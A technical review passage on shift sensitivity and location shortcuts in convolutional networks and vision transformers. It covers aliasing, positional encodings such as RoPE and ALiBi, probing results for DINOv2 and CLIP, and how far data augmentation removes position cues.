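| BlurPool | Unchanged | Reduced | No more than before |
| Polyphase sampling | Needs circular padding | Still present, but the same after each shift | Whole-pixel shifts that wrap around |
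| Alias-free network | Needs circular padding | Removed | All shifts that wrap around |

### Is this a location shortcut?

A network whose answer changes after a one-pixel shift is sensitive to position, but it needn't associate any class with a place. An object's horizontal position can be written as p = s·a + b, where b is the remainder after dividing by s. Aliasing makes the output depend on b, the object's position relative to the sampling grid, but not on a, its rough location in the image. With s = 32, an object has a remainder of 8 at both pixel 40 and pixel 168, so aliasing affects it identically in both places. Dependence on b would also explain why ResNet-50's failures formed a checkerboard in the experiments by Biscione and Bowers.

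A shortcut such as "stars are on the left" depends on the object's coarse position, a. If objects are scattered within each half of the image, every value of the remainder, b, occurs about equally often on both sides, so b is no evidence for the class. A network can get a from border effects. The Red-Green test is consistent with this, because the networks with full convolution didn't rely on height even though they downsampled.

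Artificial data can be an exception. If every star in the training set were at one exact pixel and every moon at another, the two positions could have different remainders, and the network could then separate the classes through aliasing alone. Swapping the positions would reveal that shortcut, but scattering the objects would give an unclear result, because the network would be responding to remainders rather than regions.

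We therefore shouldn't expect repairing aliasing to remove a location shortcut. BlurPool with zero padding leaves the border effects in place, so the network can still distinguish left from right. None of these researchers trained a repaired network on data where position revealed the class, so we don't know how much it would rely on position.

Full invariance to circular shifts, by contrast, mathematically rules out some location shortcuts. Michaeli and colleagues point out that moving an object over a uniform background is the same as a circular shift of the whole image. The stars and moons are single shapes on such a background. A network with circular padding, polyphase sampling and global average pooling would have to give a star the same score in every quarter, so it couldn't use the location shortcut, whatever its training data. The guarantee doesn't cover a photograph in which the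 object moves but the background stays still, because that isn't a shift of the whole image.

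## Do vision transformers and current image encoders carry position too?

Many current image encoders, the networks that turn images into features for other systems to use, are vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer's designers supply position information directly, so the network doesn't depend on the image border for it.

### How a transformer receives position

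A vision transformer turns each patch of the image, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, into a list of numbers called a token. Patches then exchange information through attention. For each patch i, a layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i from the token. The output for patch i is a weighted average of all the values,

Σ a_ij v_j, summed over j, with a_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d),

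where d is the length of the query and the weights for each patch add up to 1.

Nothing in this formula depends on where the patches are. If you shuffle them, each patch gets the same output as before, only in its new place. Without added position information, a transformer would treat an image as an unordered bag of patches. It couldn't learn that stars are in the top right, but it also couldn't tell a face from the same patches in random order.

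A positional encoding supplies the missing information. Absolute encodings add numbers to each token that identify its place. These numbers are learned during training or, in a sinusoidal encoding, calculated from sine waves of different wavelengths. The same patch then has a different token in each place, so absolute encodings aren't translation-invariant, as *Geometry without Position?* (2026) points out.

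Relative encodings act on the comparison between patches instead. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, as a point in a plane, by an angle proportional to the patch's position. If a pair turns by θ per patch, the query at place i turns by iθ and the key at place j by jθ, so position affects their dot product only through the offset i − j. The pairs turn at different speeds. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) gives the speed of pair k as b^(−2k/d), where b is a constant, so the later pairs hardly turn between neighbouring patches.

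Attention with linear biases (ALiBi) subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. In text, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the weights for token i are

softmax(q_i Kᵀ + m · [−(i − 1), …, −2, −1, 0]).

Here K contains the keys, m sets the steepness of the penalty, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For images, the penalty can be m times the distance between two patches.

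### Reading position from patches

In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how much position information reaches the output of eleven vision transformers. They used 100 electron microscope images of materials such as powders, fibres and porous sponges because these look much the same everywhere. In photographs, a probe could find position by recognising content such as sky, which is often at the top.

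For each image, they trained a linear probe on the features of a random 2.5% of the patches to predict each patch's horizontal and vertical position. They then tested it on the other patches. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always answering with the average position. It is negative if they are worse than that. They repeated the test with 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of random noise. The main results were:

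| Network | Encoding | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3-S+ | RoPE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2-S | Learned | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | Learned | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| SAM | Learned | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| DeiT | Learned | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | Learned | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | RoPE | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| ViT trained on ImageNet labels | Learned | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

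The probes scored low when given a random pattern to predict, so they were not just fitting whatever target they received.

In DINOv2, some channels formed a smooth ramp across the image regardless of its content. A probe trained on one micrograph scored 0.80 on other patches of that image, 0.59 on a different micrograph and 0.49 on a texture photograph. But setting the four most positional channels to zero lowered DINOv2's score only from 0.86 to 0.84, so other channels contain much of the same information.

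The type of encoding doesn't explain the scores, since DINOv3 and EVA02 both use RoPE but score differently. The scores divide more clearly by training. The high-scoring DINO networks and masked autoencoder learned from images without labels, while most of the low-scoring networks learned from labels or captions. SAM, which outlines objects, was trained with labels but also scored high. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that this may come from its earlier training as a masked autoencoder, or from the task of outlining objects. They have no explanation for the general pattern. A masked autoencoder has to fill in hidden patches, which requires position, but the original DINO has no such task and still scored 0.66 to 0.71.

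The low scores need some caution because the linear probes may have had few examples to learn from. If the networks received the micrographs at 600 to 800 pixels wide, 2.5% of the patches is only about 35 to 80, while CLIP describes each patch with 768 numbers. With so few examples, a linear probe finds mainly signals that stand out, so CLIP's score of 0.12 shows that position isn't prominent in its patch features, but not that it is absent.

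### How a relative encoding reveals absolute position

DINOv3's score is surprising because RoPE depends only on the offset between patches. The model may still be able to infer absolute position from the image's edges, since a patch at the left edge has no patches to its left.

For example, take a row of five patches plus an extra token that has no position, such as the class token that many vision transformers use to collect a summary of the image. Suppose that, for each patch, a layer gives a score of 0 to the extra token and to every patch further left, and a very low score to all other patches. These scores depend only on the offset between patches. The weight on the extra token is then 1 for the first patch, 1/2 for the second, and so on down to 1/5 for the fifth. If the extra token has a value of 1 and the patches have values of 0, the output at patch i is 1/i, which gives its absolute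 position.

RoPE can approximate these scores with a pair of dimensions that rotates slowly. The pair can contribute a score proportional to sin((i − j)θ), which is positive on one side of the patch and negative on the other. A distinctive patch in a fixed place could also serve as a landmark, because every other patch's offset from it gives that patch's position.

Pawlowsky and colleagues tested which encodings make this possible. They trained a single attention layer to turn a fixed 32 by 32 grid of random values into each cell's coordinates. The layer succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and RoPE encodings, but not with ALiBi or with no encoding. The failure without an encoding suggests that the layer couldn't memorise where each random value belonged. The experiment tested only one layer trained for 5,000 steps, so it doesn't rule out position information in other networks that use ALiBi.

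In a deep network, this information can build up from layer to layer. Individual channels became more positional with depth in DINOv3, which applies RoPE in every layer, but less so in DINOv2, which adds its encoding once at the start. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which removing RoPE's rotations removed position exactly. When only the early layers lacked the rotations, later layers rebuilt much of the lost spatial structure.

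### Decodable position and errors in later tasks

The probe scores measure how well position can be decoded from the features, but a classifier that receives these features may still not use position. Pawlowsky and colleagues found what seems to be such a case. They froze DINOv2 and trained a linear layer on its features to segment photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a standard benchmark. They then shifted each test image circularly, computed the features, and shifted the features back before applying the linear layer.

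A positional ramp stays fixed to the image frame, so moving the features back misaligns it with the objects, and a layer that relied on it should do worse. But the overlap between predicted and true regions fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, which suggests the layer made little use of position. Pawlowsky and colleagues expect this result whenever the training set is large enough for accidental links between position and class to average out.

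Materials scientists often have far fewer labels. They might scribble on a few areas of a micrograph and train a small classifier to label the remaining pixels. Pawlowsky and colleagues tested this on micrographs of nickel superalloys, using five images for training and 17 for testing. The classifier received the transformer's features and the outputs of standard image filters. Each round of labelling added one scribble per class to each training image. With the fewest labels, the overlap was 0.29 with DINOv2 and 0.57 with a version they had retrained to contain less position information. The best scores after more labelling were 0.69 and 0.75.

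In similar tests on battery electrodes, the classifier with DINOv2 features failed to predict some classes in the centre or at the bottom of the image. With only a few scribbles, a class can easily be labelled in just one part of the training image, so position becomes a shortcut that the small classifier learns from the DINOv2 features. The location of the errors is better evidence for this than the difference in overlap, because retraining DINOv2 may have changed its features in other ways.

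Transformers also appear to use position in ordinary classification. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* found that moving positional features between patches reduced ImageNet accuracy more than matched control changes did. However, the result doesn't show that a network associates classes with places, because it could need position to recognise how an object's parts fit together.

### Replacing the encoding

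Pawlowsky and colleagues made the less positional version of DINOv2 by removing its learned position encoding and adding ALiBi to every attention layer. They then trained the network on ordinary photographs to reproduce the original features, with the four most positional channels of those features set to zero.

They measured distances as if the image wrapped around, so that the leftmost patch was next to the rightmost one. Every patch then has the same set of distances to the others, so the edge can no longer be used to tell where a patch is. They also fixed m at 1 throughout, because position gradients could reappear when training adjusted it.

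The new network's R² was −0.06 on micrographs, compared with 0.86 for DINOv2. On textures it was 0.26, perhaps because some of those photographs have real gradients in colour or depth. The same method lowered DINOv3's R² on micrographs from 0.97 to −0.31. A network retrained in the same way with a sinusoidal encoding learned the position ramps again, so retraining alone doesn't remove them.

Removing position didn't make the features much less useful. The overlap on Pascal VOC 2012 was 0.769 with ALiBi and 0.762 with the original DINOv2, and on ADE20K, another segmentation benchmark, it was 0.239 and 0.240. A version with no positional encoding did almost as well, at 0.757 and 0.235, but it had trouble with identical patches that belonged to different things, such as a cat's white shoulder against a white background.

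The remedy has drawbacks. It raised the graphics memory needed for a 1,500 by 1,500 pixel image from 240 MB to 765 MB. When the experimenters enlarged images to 1,246 pixels, the features followed local colour and texture more than whole objects. Position can also be useful, for instance in images of layered materials. Pawlowsky and colleagues did not test whether a network like DINOv2 could learn equally good features if trained with ALiBi from the start.

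### Small shifts in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP

Shift sensitivity in a transformer can come from the patches as well as the position encoding. Cutting an image into patches is equivalent to a convolution that moves one whole patch at a time, so it downsamples heavily. With patches 14 pixels wide, only one shift in 196 (14²) moves each patch's content exactly into another patch. Any other shift changes the content of the patches.

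Some researchers hoped that training on enough images would make networks stable anyway. Shifman and Weiss tested this with DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion pairs of images and captions. They used the same realistic crop shifts as in their test of the alias-free network. The "worst shift" columns give the share of images for which no allowed shift changed the result:

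| Network | Same class, random 1-pixel shift | Same class, worst 1-pixel shift | Same class, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Same nearest picture, worst 1-pixel shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 84.16% | 62.42% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 65.25% | 57.01% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92% | 94.35% | 85.65% | 65.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 69.78% | 46.33% |

DINOv2 was more stable than ResNet-50 but slightly less stable than ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, so very large training sets didn't solve the problem. The comparison between DINOv2 and OpenCLIP is less certain because Shifman and Weiss measured DINOv2's accuracy with a trained linear classifier but OpenCLIP's by finding similar images. The test in the last column is demanding because all the candidate pictures came from the same class.

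The crop-selection method also made DINOv2 more stable. With a random scoring rule, no one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 98.68% of images, though accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%. For circular shifts, the method can consider every crop that wraps around, so it chooses the same crop however the image is shifted. DINOv2's predictions then stayed the same after every whole-pixel shift, with 83.9% accuracy.

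### A vision transformer without aliasing

In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) extended the alias-free approach from convolutional networks to transformers. They started from XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers. Their version reduces the resolution in several steps, removing fine detail before each step, and uses circular padding and no positional encoding.

Attention needs a different form because a shift of a few pixels is only a fraction of a patch. Softmax attention compares individual patches and applies a nonlinear function to the results, so its output doesn't simply move with the image after such a shift. Michaeli and Soudry use attention of the form

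Q f(KᵀV),

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the patches, and f can be any function of the matrix KᵀV. Each entry of this matrix is a sum over all places,

(KᵀV)_ab = Σ K[n, a] · V[n, b], summed over n.

If the image shifts circularly, the keys K and values V shift together, so KᵀV, which sums over patches, stays the same. The layer multiplies every query by the same matrix f(KᵀV), so its output shifts exactly as the queries do. This also holds for fractional shifts if the signals contain no detail too fine for the grid to represent. XCiT's own attention, which compares channels instead of patches, has the same property.

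The results for the small version of XCiT on ImageNet, with circular shifts, were:

| Measure | Original | With polyphase sampling | Alias-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Same answer, whole-pixel shift | 91.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Same answer, half-pixel shift | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Correct at every whole-pixel shift up to 6 pixels | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
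| Correct at every half-pixel step up to 3 pixels | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

The alias-free version falls just short of perfect consistency because it keeps the ordinary activation function, computed on a finer grid. Polynomial activations brought an even smaller version of the network closer to 100% consistency, but lowered its accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. With realistic crops shifted by up to six pixels, the alias-free network was more robust than the original XCiT and three other transformers, and the plain vision transformer got worse fastest.

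Removing the positional encoding from the smallest ordinary XCiT raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%. The network may still have used position, because its convolutional layers had zero padding and could get position from the border.

### Models that combine images and language

Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that CLIP and related networks often miss objects away from the centre. They used photographs of a small object on, under or beside a piece of furniture and had each network choose between four descriptions. The correct one named both the object and the furniture. All 17 networks did better when the object was on the furniture, which put it near the centre, than when it was under or beside the furniture. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 76.7% for OpenAI's larger CLIP network, and from 87.6% to 46.0% for a similar OpenCLIP network.

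An object under a table may also be harder to see, so Chew and colleagues placed pictures of a fixed size on textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a grid or in its outer ring. Two OpenCLIP networks still did worse when the picture was in the outer ring. In the examples the researchers inspected, the class token attended mostly to the centre, while other tokens still contained information about the object at the side.

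CLIP scored only 0.12 in the probing study, so a network can be sensitive to position even when position is hard to read from its patches. The probe used patch features, whereas CLIP's answer here depends on the summary. CLIP fails to report an object because of where the object is, but it isn't using the location as evidence for a class.

Multimodal language models such as Qwen2.5-VL usually pass the patch features to a language model, so a weak summary needn't affect them. Their accuracy can still depend on position. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) placed a picture that matched a caption in a three by three grid with eight distractors, and asked the models whether any picture matched the caption. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 65.9% to 77.8% for LLaVA-v1.6, depending on which cell held the matching picture.

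Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences to the language model, where each image token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the vision encoder, the similarity between image and caption features hardly changed with position. But they tested this with single pictures on a white background, so distractors could still have affected the encoder in the main experiment. Every grid contained a match, so the accuracy figures measure how often the model answered yes.

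Some questions require position, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the position codes in the vision encoder, giving each image patch the code of its mirror-image column. On 383 such questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B then gave the same answer as for a truly mirrored image 93.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% without the change. Mirroring the column positions in the language model changed almost no answers.

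Some of these changes could come from general disruption, since there are only two possible answers. Shifting the position codes by half the image's width also flipped most answers, but this shift reverses the order of two objects in different halves of the image. Across four models, rearrangements that reversed the objects' order flipped 60% to 74% of the answers, compared with 19% to 50% for those that kept it. The order in the position codes therefore seems to affect the answer beyond the effect of general disruption. When Cui and colleagues removed the column information from the encoders of three models, accuracy on these questions fell to between 48.0% and 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

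## Does data augmentation remove the location shortcut?

Data augmentation removes a location shortcut only if an object's position in the augmented images no longer gives information about its class. Many common augmentations, such as small random shifts and crops, move objects too little to achieve this.

### How far do the objects have to move?

Suppose one class always appears at the same place in a row of pixels, and the other class always appears 16 pixels further right. During training, augmentation shifts each image left or right by up to s pixels, with every shift equally likely. Each class then covers a range 2s pixels wide.

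Now take the best classifier that knows only the object's position. If the two ranges don't overlap, it is always right. If they do, they share a strip 2s − d pixels wide, where d is the original gap between the classes. Inside the strip the classifier can only guess, so it gets half of those images wrong. For any s of at least d/2, its accuracy is

1 − ½ · (2s − d)/(2s) = ½ + d/(4s).

With d = 16 this gives:

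| Largest shift s | Share of images in the strip | Best accuracy from position alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 pixels | 0% | 100% |
| 8 pixels | 0% | 100% |
| 12 pixels | 33% | 83% |
| 16 pixels | 50% | 75% |
| 32 pixels | 75% | 62.5% |

A common augmentation for small photographs is a random crop that shifts the image by up to four pixels. If the classes' positions were 16 pixels apart, roughly the gap in the Red-Green test, position would still predict the class of every training image.

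Larger shifts weaken the location cue but never quite remove it, because each object still starts from its class's usual place. Bringing the position rule within one percentage point of chance would take shifts of up to 400 pixels. Placing every object at a random point on the canvas, regardless of where it started, works much better. Both classes then have the same distribution of positions, so the position rule scores 50%.

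Random placement can still leave a location shortcut if the objects differ in size. In a row of 100 pixels, the centre of an object 20 pixels wide can lie anywhere from 10 to 90, but the centre of an object 40 pixels wide can lie only between 20 and 80. A centre at 15 therefore identifies the smaller object, and the best rule based on position alone is 62.5% accurate. Drawing every centre from the range 20 to 80 removes this shortcut.

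Augmentation may be able to remove the shortcut without reducing position's predictive accuracy to chance. In the DiagViB-6 experiments, ResNet-18 stopped using position as a shortcut once 10% or more of the training images broke the usual pairing of digit and region. But those exceptions covered every combination of digit and region, whereas random shifts produce exceptions only in the shared strip. With s = 12, position still perfectly predicts the class of two thirds of the images. A network could classify the whole training set correctly by using shape inside the strip and position outside it, and it would fail outside the strip if the classes swapped positions.

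### What networks learn from shifted images

In most augmentation experiments, position never indicated the class, so they test only whether a network can recognise an object in a new place. Augmentation helps a great deal with this easier problem.

Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the effect of data augmentation with that of architecture. He placed handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, in 40-by-40-pixel frames. One training set had 50,000 centred digits. The other had four shifted versions of each of 12,500 of those digits, moved by one to ten pixels, so both sets were the same size. He measured shift sensitivity as the distance a network's output scores moved when a digit moved, divided by the typical distance between the scores of different classes. A value of 0 means the scores did not change, and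 1 means they changed as much as they typically differ between classes.

All five architectures were much less sensitive to a digit's location when trained on shifted digits. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive than networks with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred ones. Depth and filter size mattered less than the training data. These networks had a fully connected layer instead of global pooling, so the result doesn't mean that architecture always matters less than training data.

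Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, removed the weight sharing that defines convolution, so that each place in the image has its own filter. They trained these "free" networks and ordinary convolutional networks on images randomly shifted by up to a given percentage of their width and height, then tested both on images shifted by up to 25%.

| Largest training shift | MNIST, shared filters | MNIST, separate filters | CIFAR-10, shared filters | CIFAR-10, separate filters |
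| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 36.7% | 37.2% | 44.5% | 43.3% |
| 10% | 83.8% | 81.3% | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| 20% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| 30% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.9% | 68.4% |
| 40% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 74.3% | 68.0% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 65.3% | 58.3% |

Without augmentation, networks with and without shared filters were almost equally accurate on shifted images, probably because both end in fully connected layers. With augmentation, the separate filters in the network without sharing became more alike, so that network learned an approximate form of convolution from the data.

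Very large training shifts erased the accuracy gained from smaller ones. On unshifted CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 77.4% with training shifts of up to 30%, but was only 66.9% with shifts of up to 99%.

### Can a small crop teach a large shift?

In those experiments, the best training shifts were about as large as the test shifts or larger. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, tested whether networks can cope with shifts larger than any they saw in training. Gunasekar put each CIFAR-10 photograph in the middle of a larger frame, with an 8-pixel border in the dataset's average colour, and enlarged the result for the network. For the test, Gunasekar moved the photograph to each of the 289 possible positions in the frame. Nothing was cut off, and the test images had the same scale and border colour as the training images.

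One version of ResNet-18 scored 91.48% in its best place and 87.97% in its worst when trained without augmentation. After training with mirror flips and random crops of up to 4 pixels, it scored 95.96% and 95.63%, although the test moved photographs by up to 8 pixels in each direction. For convolutional networks, even one-pixel crops gave nearly the same accuracy everywhere. (This version of ResNet-18 rescales its responses with group normalisation. With the more usual batch normalisation and no augmentation, accuracy ranged from 90.85% down to 81.82%.)

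Gunasekar also trained CaiT, a vision transformer, and ResMLP, which mixes image patches with fully connected layers. Without augmentation, their accuracy fell by as much as 30% to 50% after large shifts, compared with about 10% for convolutional networks. Flips and 4-pixel crops made them more robust but still left them well behind in accuracy. A stronger recipe added random colour and shape changes, erased patches and blended images. The accuracies on centred photographs were:

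| Training | ResNet-18 (batch norm) | CaiT | ResMLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 90.85% | 77.58% | 79.99% |
| Flips and 4-pixel crops | 96.10% | 87.69% | 87.73% |
| Strong recipe without shifts | 96.35% | 95.09% | 91.90% |
| Strong recipe with 4-pixel crops | 97.74% | 97.25% | 96.03% |

With the last recipe, CaiT was about as robust to shifts as ResNet-18. ResMLP began to fall behind once the horizontal and vertical shifts added up to more than 10 or 12 pixels. On TinyImageNet, a more varied dataset where the total shift could reach 32 pixels, ResMLP stayed robust to shifts of up to about 14 pixels and CaiT to about 20. The training crops had shifted images by at most 8 pixels in total.

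The third row of the table shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge augmentation. Without crops or other changes to position, the strong recipe raised CaiT's accuracy on centred photographs by more than 17 points but hardly improved its robustness to shifts.

Aliasing may explain why 4-pixel crops prepare a convolutional network for an 8-pixel shift. It makes the output depend on an object's position relative to the sampling grid, which repeats every 16 input pixels in Gunasekar's version of ResNet-18. Enlarging the frame from 48 to 224 pixels turns a shift of one photograph pixel into about 4.7 input pixels. Crops of up to 4 pixels either way therefore cover about 37 input pixels, more than two full steps of the grid, so a larger shift mostly repeats alignments that occurred in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because one-pixel crops cover just over half a step. A transformer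 with a learned position encoding has a different code for every position, which may be why CaiT needed more augmentation.

None of this shows that the networks stopped using position. As Gunasekar points out, the test doesn't penalise position-dependent features, so a network with a separate cat detector for every place in the frame would pass it. During training, the photographs of every class were in the middle of the frame, so there was no location shortcut for augmentation to remove.

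### Invariance for familiar images only

Azulay and Weiss found that the ImageNet networks they tested often changed their answers when a photograph was shifted by one pixel, even though the networks had trained on random crops, which made the original and shifted versions equally likely to appear in training.

To explain this, they distinguish fully invariant systems, which give the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, from partially invariant ones, which do so only for patterns that resemble their training data. Augmentation rewards only partial invariance, because the loss is computed only on the training images and their altered copies.

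ImageNet makes the limitation worse, because photographers tend to frame their subjects in the same way. When Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in photographs of Tibetan terriers, they found nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit such pictures without learning to recognise a terrier that is small or off to one side.

They tested this by comparing each new photograph with its ten most similar training images, using the features of ResNet-50. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even though all of these test images were cropped the same way as the training images. The photograph's size had a similar effect. When they placed a photograph on a black background at close to the full input size, a one-pixel change altered the answer about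 10% of the time. When the photograph was about 100 pixels in size, the rate rose to about 30% for the more modern networks.

The researchers also trained three copies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. One had no augmentation, one trained on photographs shrunk and moved around a black background, and one trained on enlarged and cropped photographs. Each kind of augmentation improved stability mainly for images made in the same way. The researchers found no sign that either augmented network had learned translation invariance as a general rule.

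Gunasekar's results differ from Azulay and Weiss's largely because of the test images. Gunasekar trained and tested networks on photographs of the same size in the same kind of frame, so the test images resembled the training images in everything but position. Azulay and Weiss often tested pretrained networks on sizes and backgrounds that were rare or absent in training. The two sets of results are consistent if augmentation teaches a network to handle shifts, sometimes larger than those in training, but only in images that otherwise resemble its training data.

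The two studies also measure different things. Azulay and Weiss count how often the answer for an individual image changes, while Gunasekar compares average accuracy in different places. An accuracy of 95.96% in one place and 95.63% in another guarantees only that the network gives the same answer for at least 91.59% of images, because the errors could fall on different images each time. So a network can look almost perfectly robust on average and still change its answer for a noticeable share of images. (Neither study's figures here are for the most damaging shift of each image, which an adversary would choose.)

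### Can a network carry the lesson over to new objects?

Augmentation can teach a network more than how to handle familiar images. After seeing one set of objects in many locations, a network can be much better at recognizing new objects that it learned in only one location. Biscione and Bowers taught VGG16 handwritten letters at the left edge of the image and tested it on the same letters all over the image. It scored about 5% without pretraining, close to the guessing rate of 3.8%, and 84% after pretraining on ImageNet.

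They suspected that the random crops used in ImageNet training were responsible, so they pretrained on simple objects placed all over a black canvas. After learning letters in every position and then digits in one position, VGG16 recognised the digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy. Pretraining on complex objects helped with simple ones, but pretraining on simple objects often didn't help with complex ones.

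Accuracy after the second round of training can hide what the network had learned in the first, so they also compared its features directly. Let T be the average similarity between the features of an object in two different places, and U the average similarity between the features of different objects. Their measure is

I = (T − U)/(1 − U).

The score is 1 if moving an object leaves its features unchanged, and 0 if moving it changes them as much as replacing it with another object would. Without subtracting U, a network that gives every image the same features would seem perfectly invariant. Untrained networks mostly scored below 0.2. After training on objects in all positions, networks scored near 1 on those objects and about 0.83 on kinds of objects they had never seen.

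Augmenting the data during pretraining does not protect the invariance if later training ties objects to one place. Networks that had learned three-dimensional objects in every position reached at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects in a single place, their accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.56%, apparently because they had learned to ignore the areas that were now always empty.

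In a variant of their nine-area experiment, Biscione and Bowers showed VGG16 the letters T to Z only in the upper right quarter of the image and the letters A to S only in the rest. Again, it recognised each letter only where it had seen it. They then let some letters appear everywhere and kept others in the upper right quarter. The network still didn't fully recognise the restricted letters elsewhere. They conclude that objects of every class have to appear in every position during training.

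So augmenting only the rare classes in a dataset could leave the network relying on the usual locations of the other classes. But VGG16 lacks global pooling, and a network with it might transfer more between classes.

### Training the features to match

Ordinary augmentation asks only that shifted copies get the same label, and a network can satisfy this while its features change with position. In their study of global pooling, Islam and colleagues added a direct penalty for such changes. Their method, AugShift, takes two crops of the same image and computes the features z₁ and z₂ after global average pooling. The loss is

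L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + λ · MSE(z₁, z₂),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the usual classification losses for the two crops, MSE is the average squared difference between the two sets of features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The results for ResNet-18, with consistency measured for random shifts of up to 8 pixels, were:

| Dataset | Measure | Standard | AugShift | BlurPool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.4% |
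| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 70.1% | 85.6% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 93.1% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 90.8% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 69.7% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 89.5% | 90.2% | 90.5% |

AugShift gave large gains on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. On ImageNet it raised consistency by less than a point, and BlurPool did slightly better on both measures.

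The penalty can discourage a location shortcut only if the two crops put the object in different regions. The made-up network from the start has a score, s + 2q, that depends on which quarter of the image the object is in. If both crops leave a star in the same quarter, q doesn't change and the penalty on it is zero. Small crops would therefore make that network's features more stable without removing the shortcut.

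### Augmentations that miss the cue

An augmentation can alter images a lot and still leave a shortcut intact. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, point out that augmentation may fail if none of its transformations disrupts the shortcut. They trained ResNet-50 to tell water birds from land birds on images where 90% of the birds had a matching background. Random flips and rotations, which still leave a water bird in front of water, did worse than the method the researchers proposed when the test images broke the link between bird and background.

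Flips and rotations change an object's position, but the right choice depends on the shortcut. In the original toy problem, the stars were in the top right and bottom left quarters. Rotating an image by 180 degrees moves a star from one of these quarters to the other, so the shortcut still works, but mirroring half of the images from left to right spreads the stars and the moons evenly over all four quarters. In the Red-Green problem, the same mirror flip would reverse the order of the colours and change the correct answer, so you would have to flip the images from top to bottom instead.

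Augmentations designed to remove another shortcut can also leave an object's position unchanged. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes an image x as a foreground x ⊙ m and a background x ⊙ (1 − m), where the mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Replacing only the background keeps the object in the same place.

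In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) targeted networks that recognise a class by a few frequencies (patterns of a particular fineness in the image). Their method filters some training images to keep only the frequencies that matter most for another class. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.49% to as much as 81.4%. But filtering an image and then shifting it gives the same result as shifting it and then filtering it (ignoring the border), so this method doesn't separate position from class either.

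If the dataset records where each object is, you can also give different weights to the training images instead of altering them. Makar and colleagues weight an image with label y and shortcut value v by

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v).

Suppose stars and moons are equally common, with 90% of stars on the left and 90% of moons on the right. A star on the left gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and a star on the right gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. In the weighted data, the side no longer predicts the class. Makar and colleagues combine these weights with a penalty that makes the features similar for different values of the shortcut.

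Weighting can't help if every star is on the left, as in the stars and moons problem, because there are no stars on the right to give more weight to. Augmentation has an advantage here because it can create the missing combinations of shape and position.

### Moving the object itself

The most direct way to do this is to cut the object out and put it somewhere else. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, argue that standard augmentations largely preserve where objects appear in a dataset. Their method works in two steps:

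1. Before training, a segmentation model outlines the object in each ImageNet photograph, and a second model fills the hole with plausible background.
2. During training, the method pastes each object at a uniformly random place on one of these backgrounds, with some variation in size.

Combined with basic augmentation, ForAug raised the ImageNet accuracy of a medium-sized vision transformer from 69.5% to 75.5%. With stronger augmentation, ResNet-50 gained only half a point, from 78.3% to 78.8%, and one small transformer gained nothing. Models trained with ForAug also had a weaker preference for the centre in tests that moved the objects to different places.

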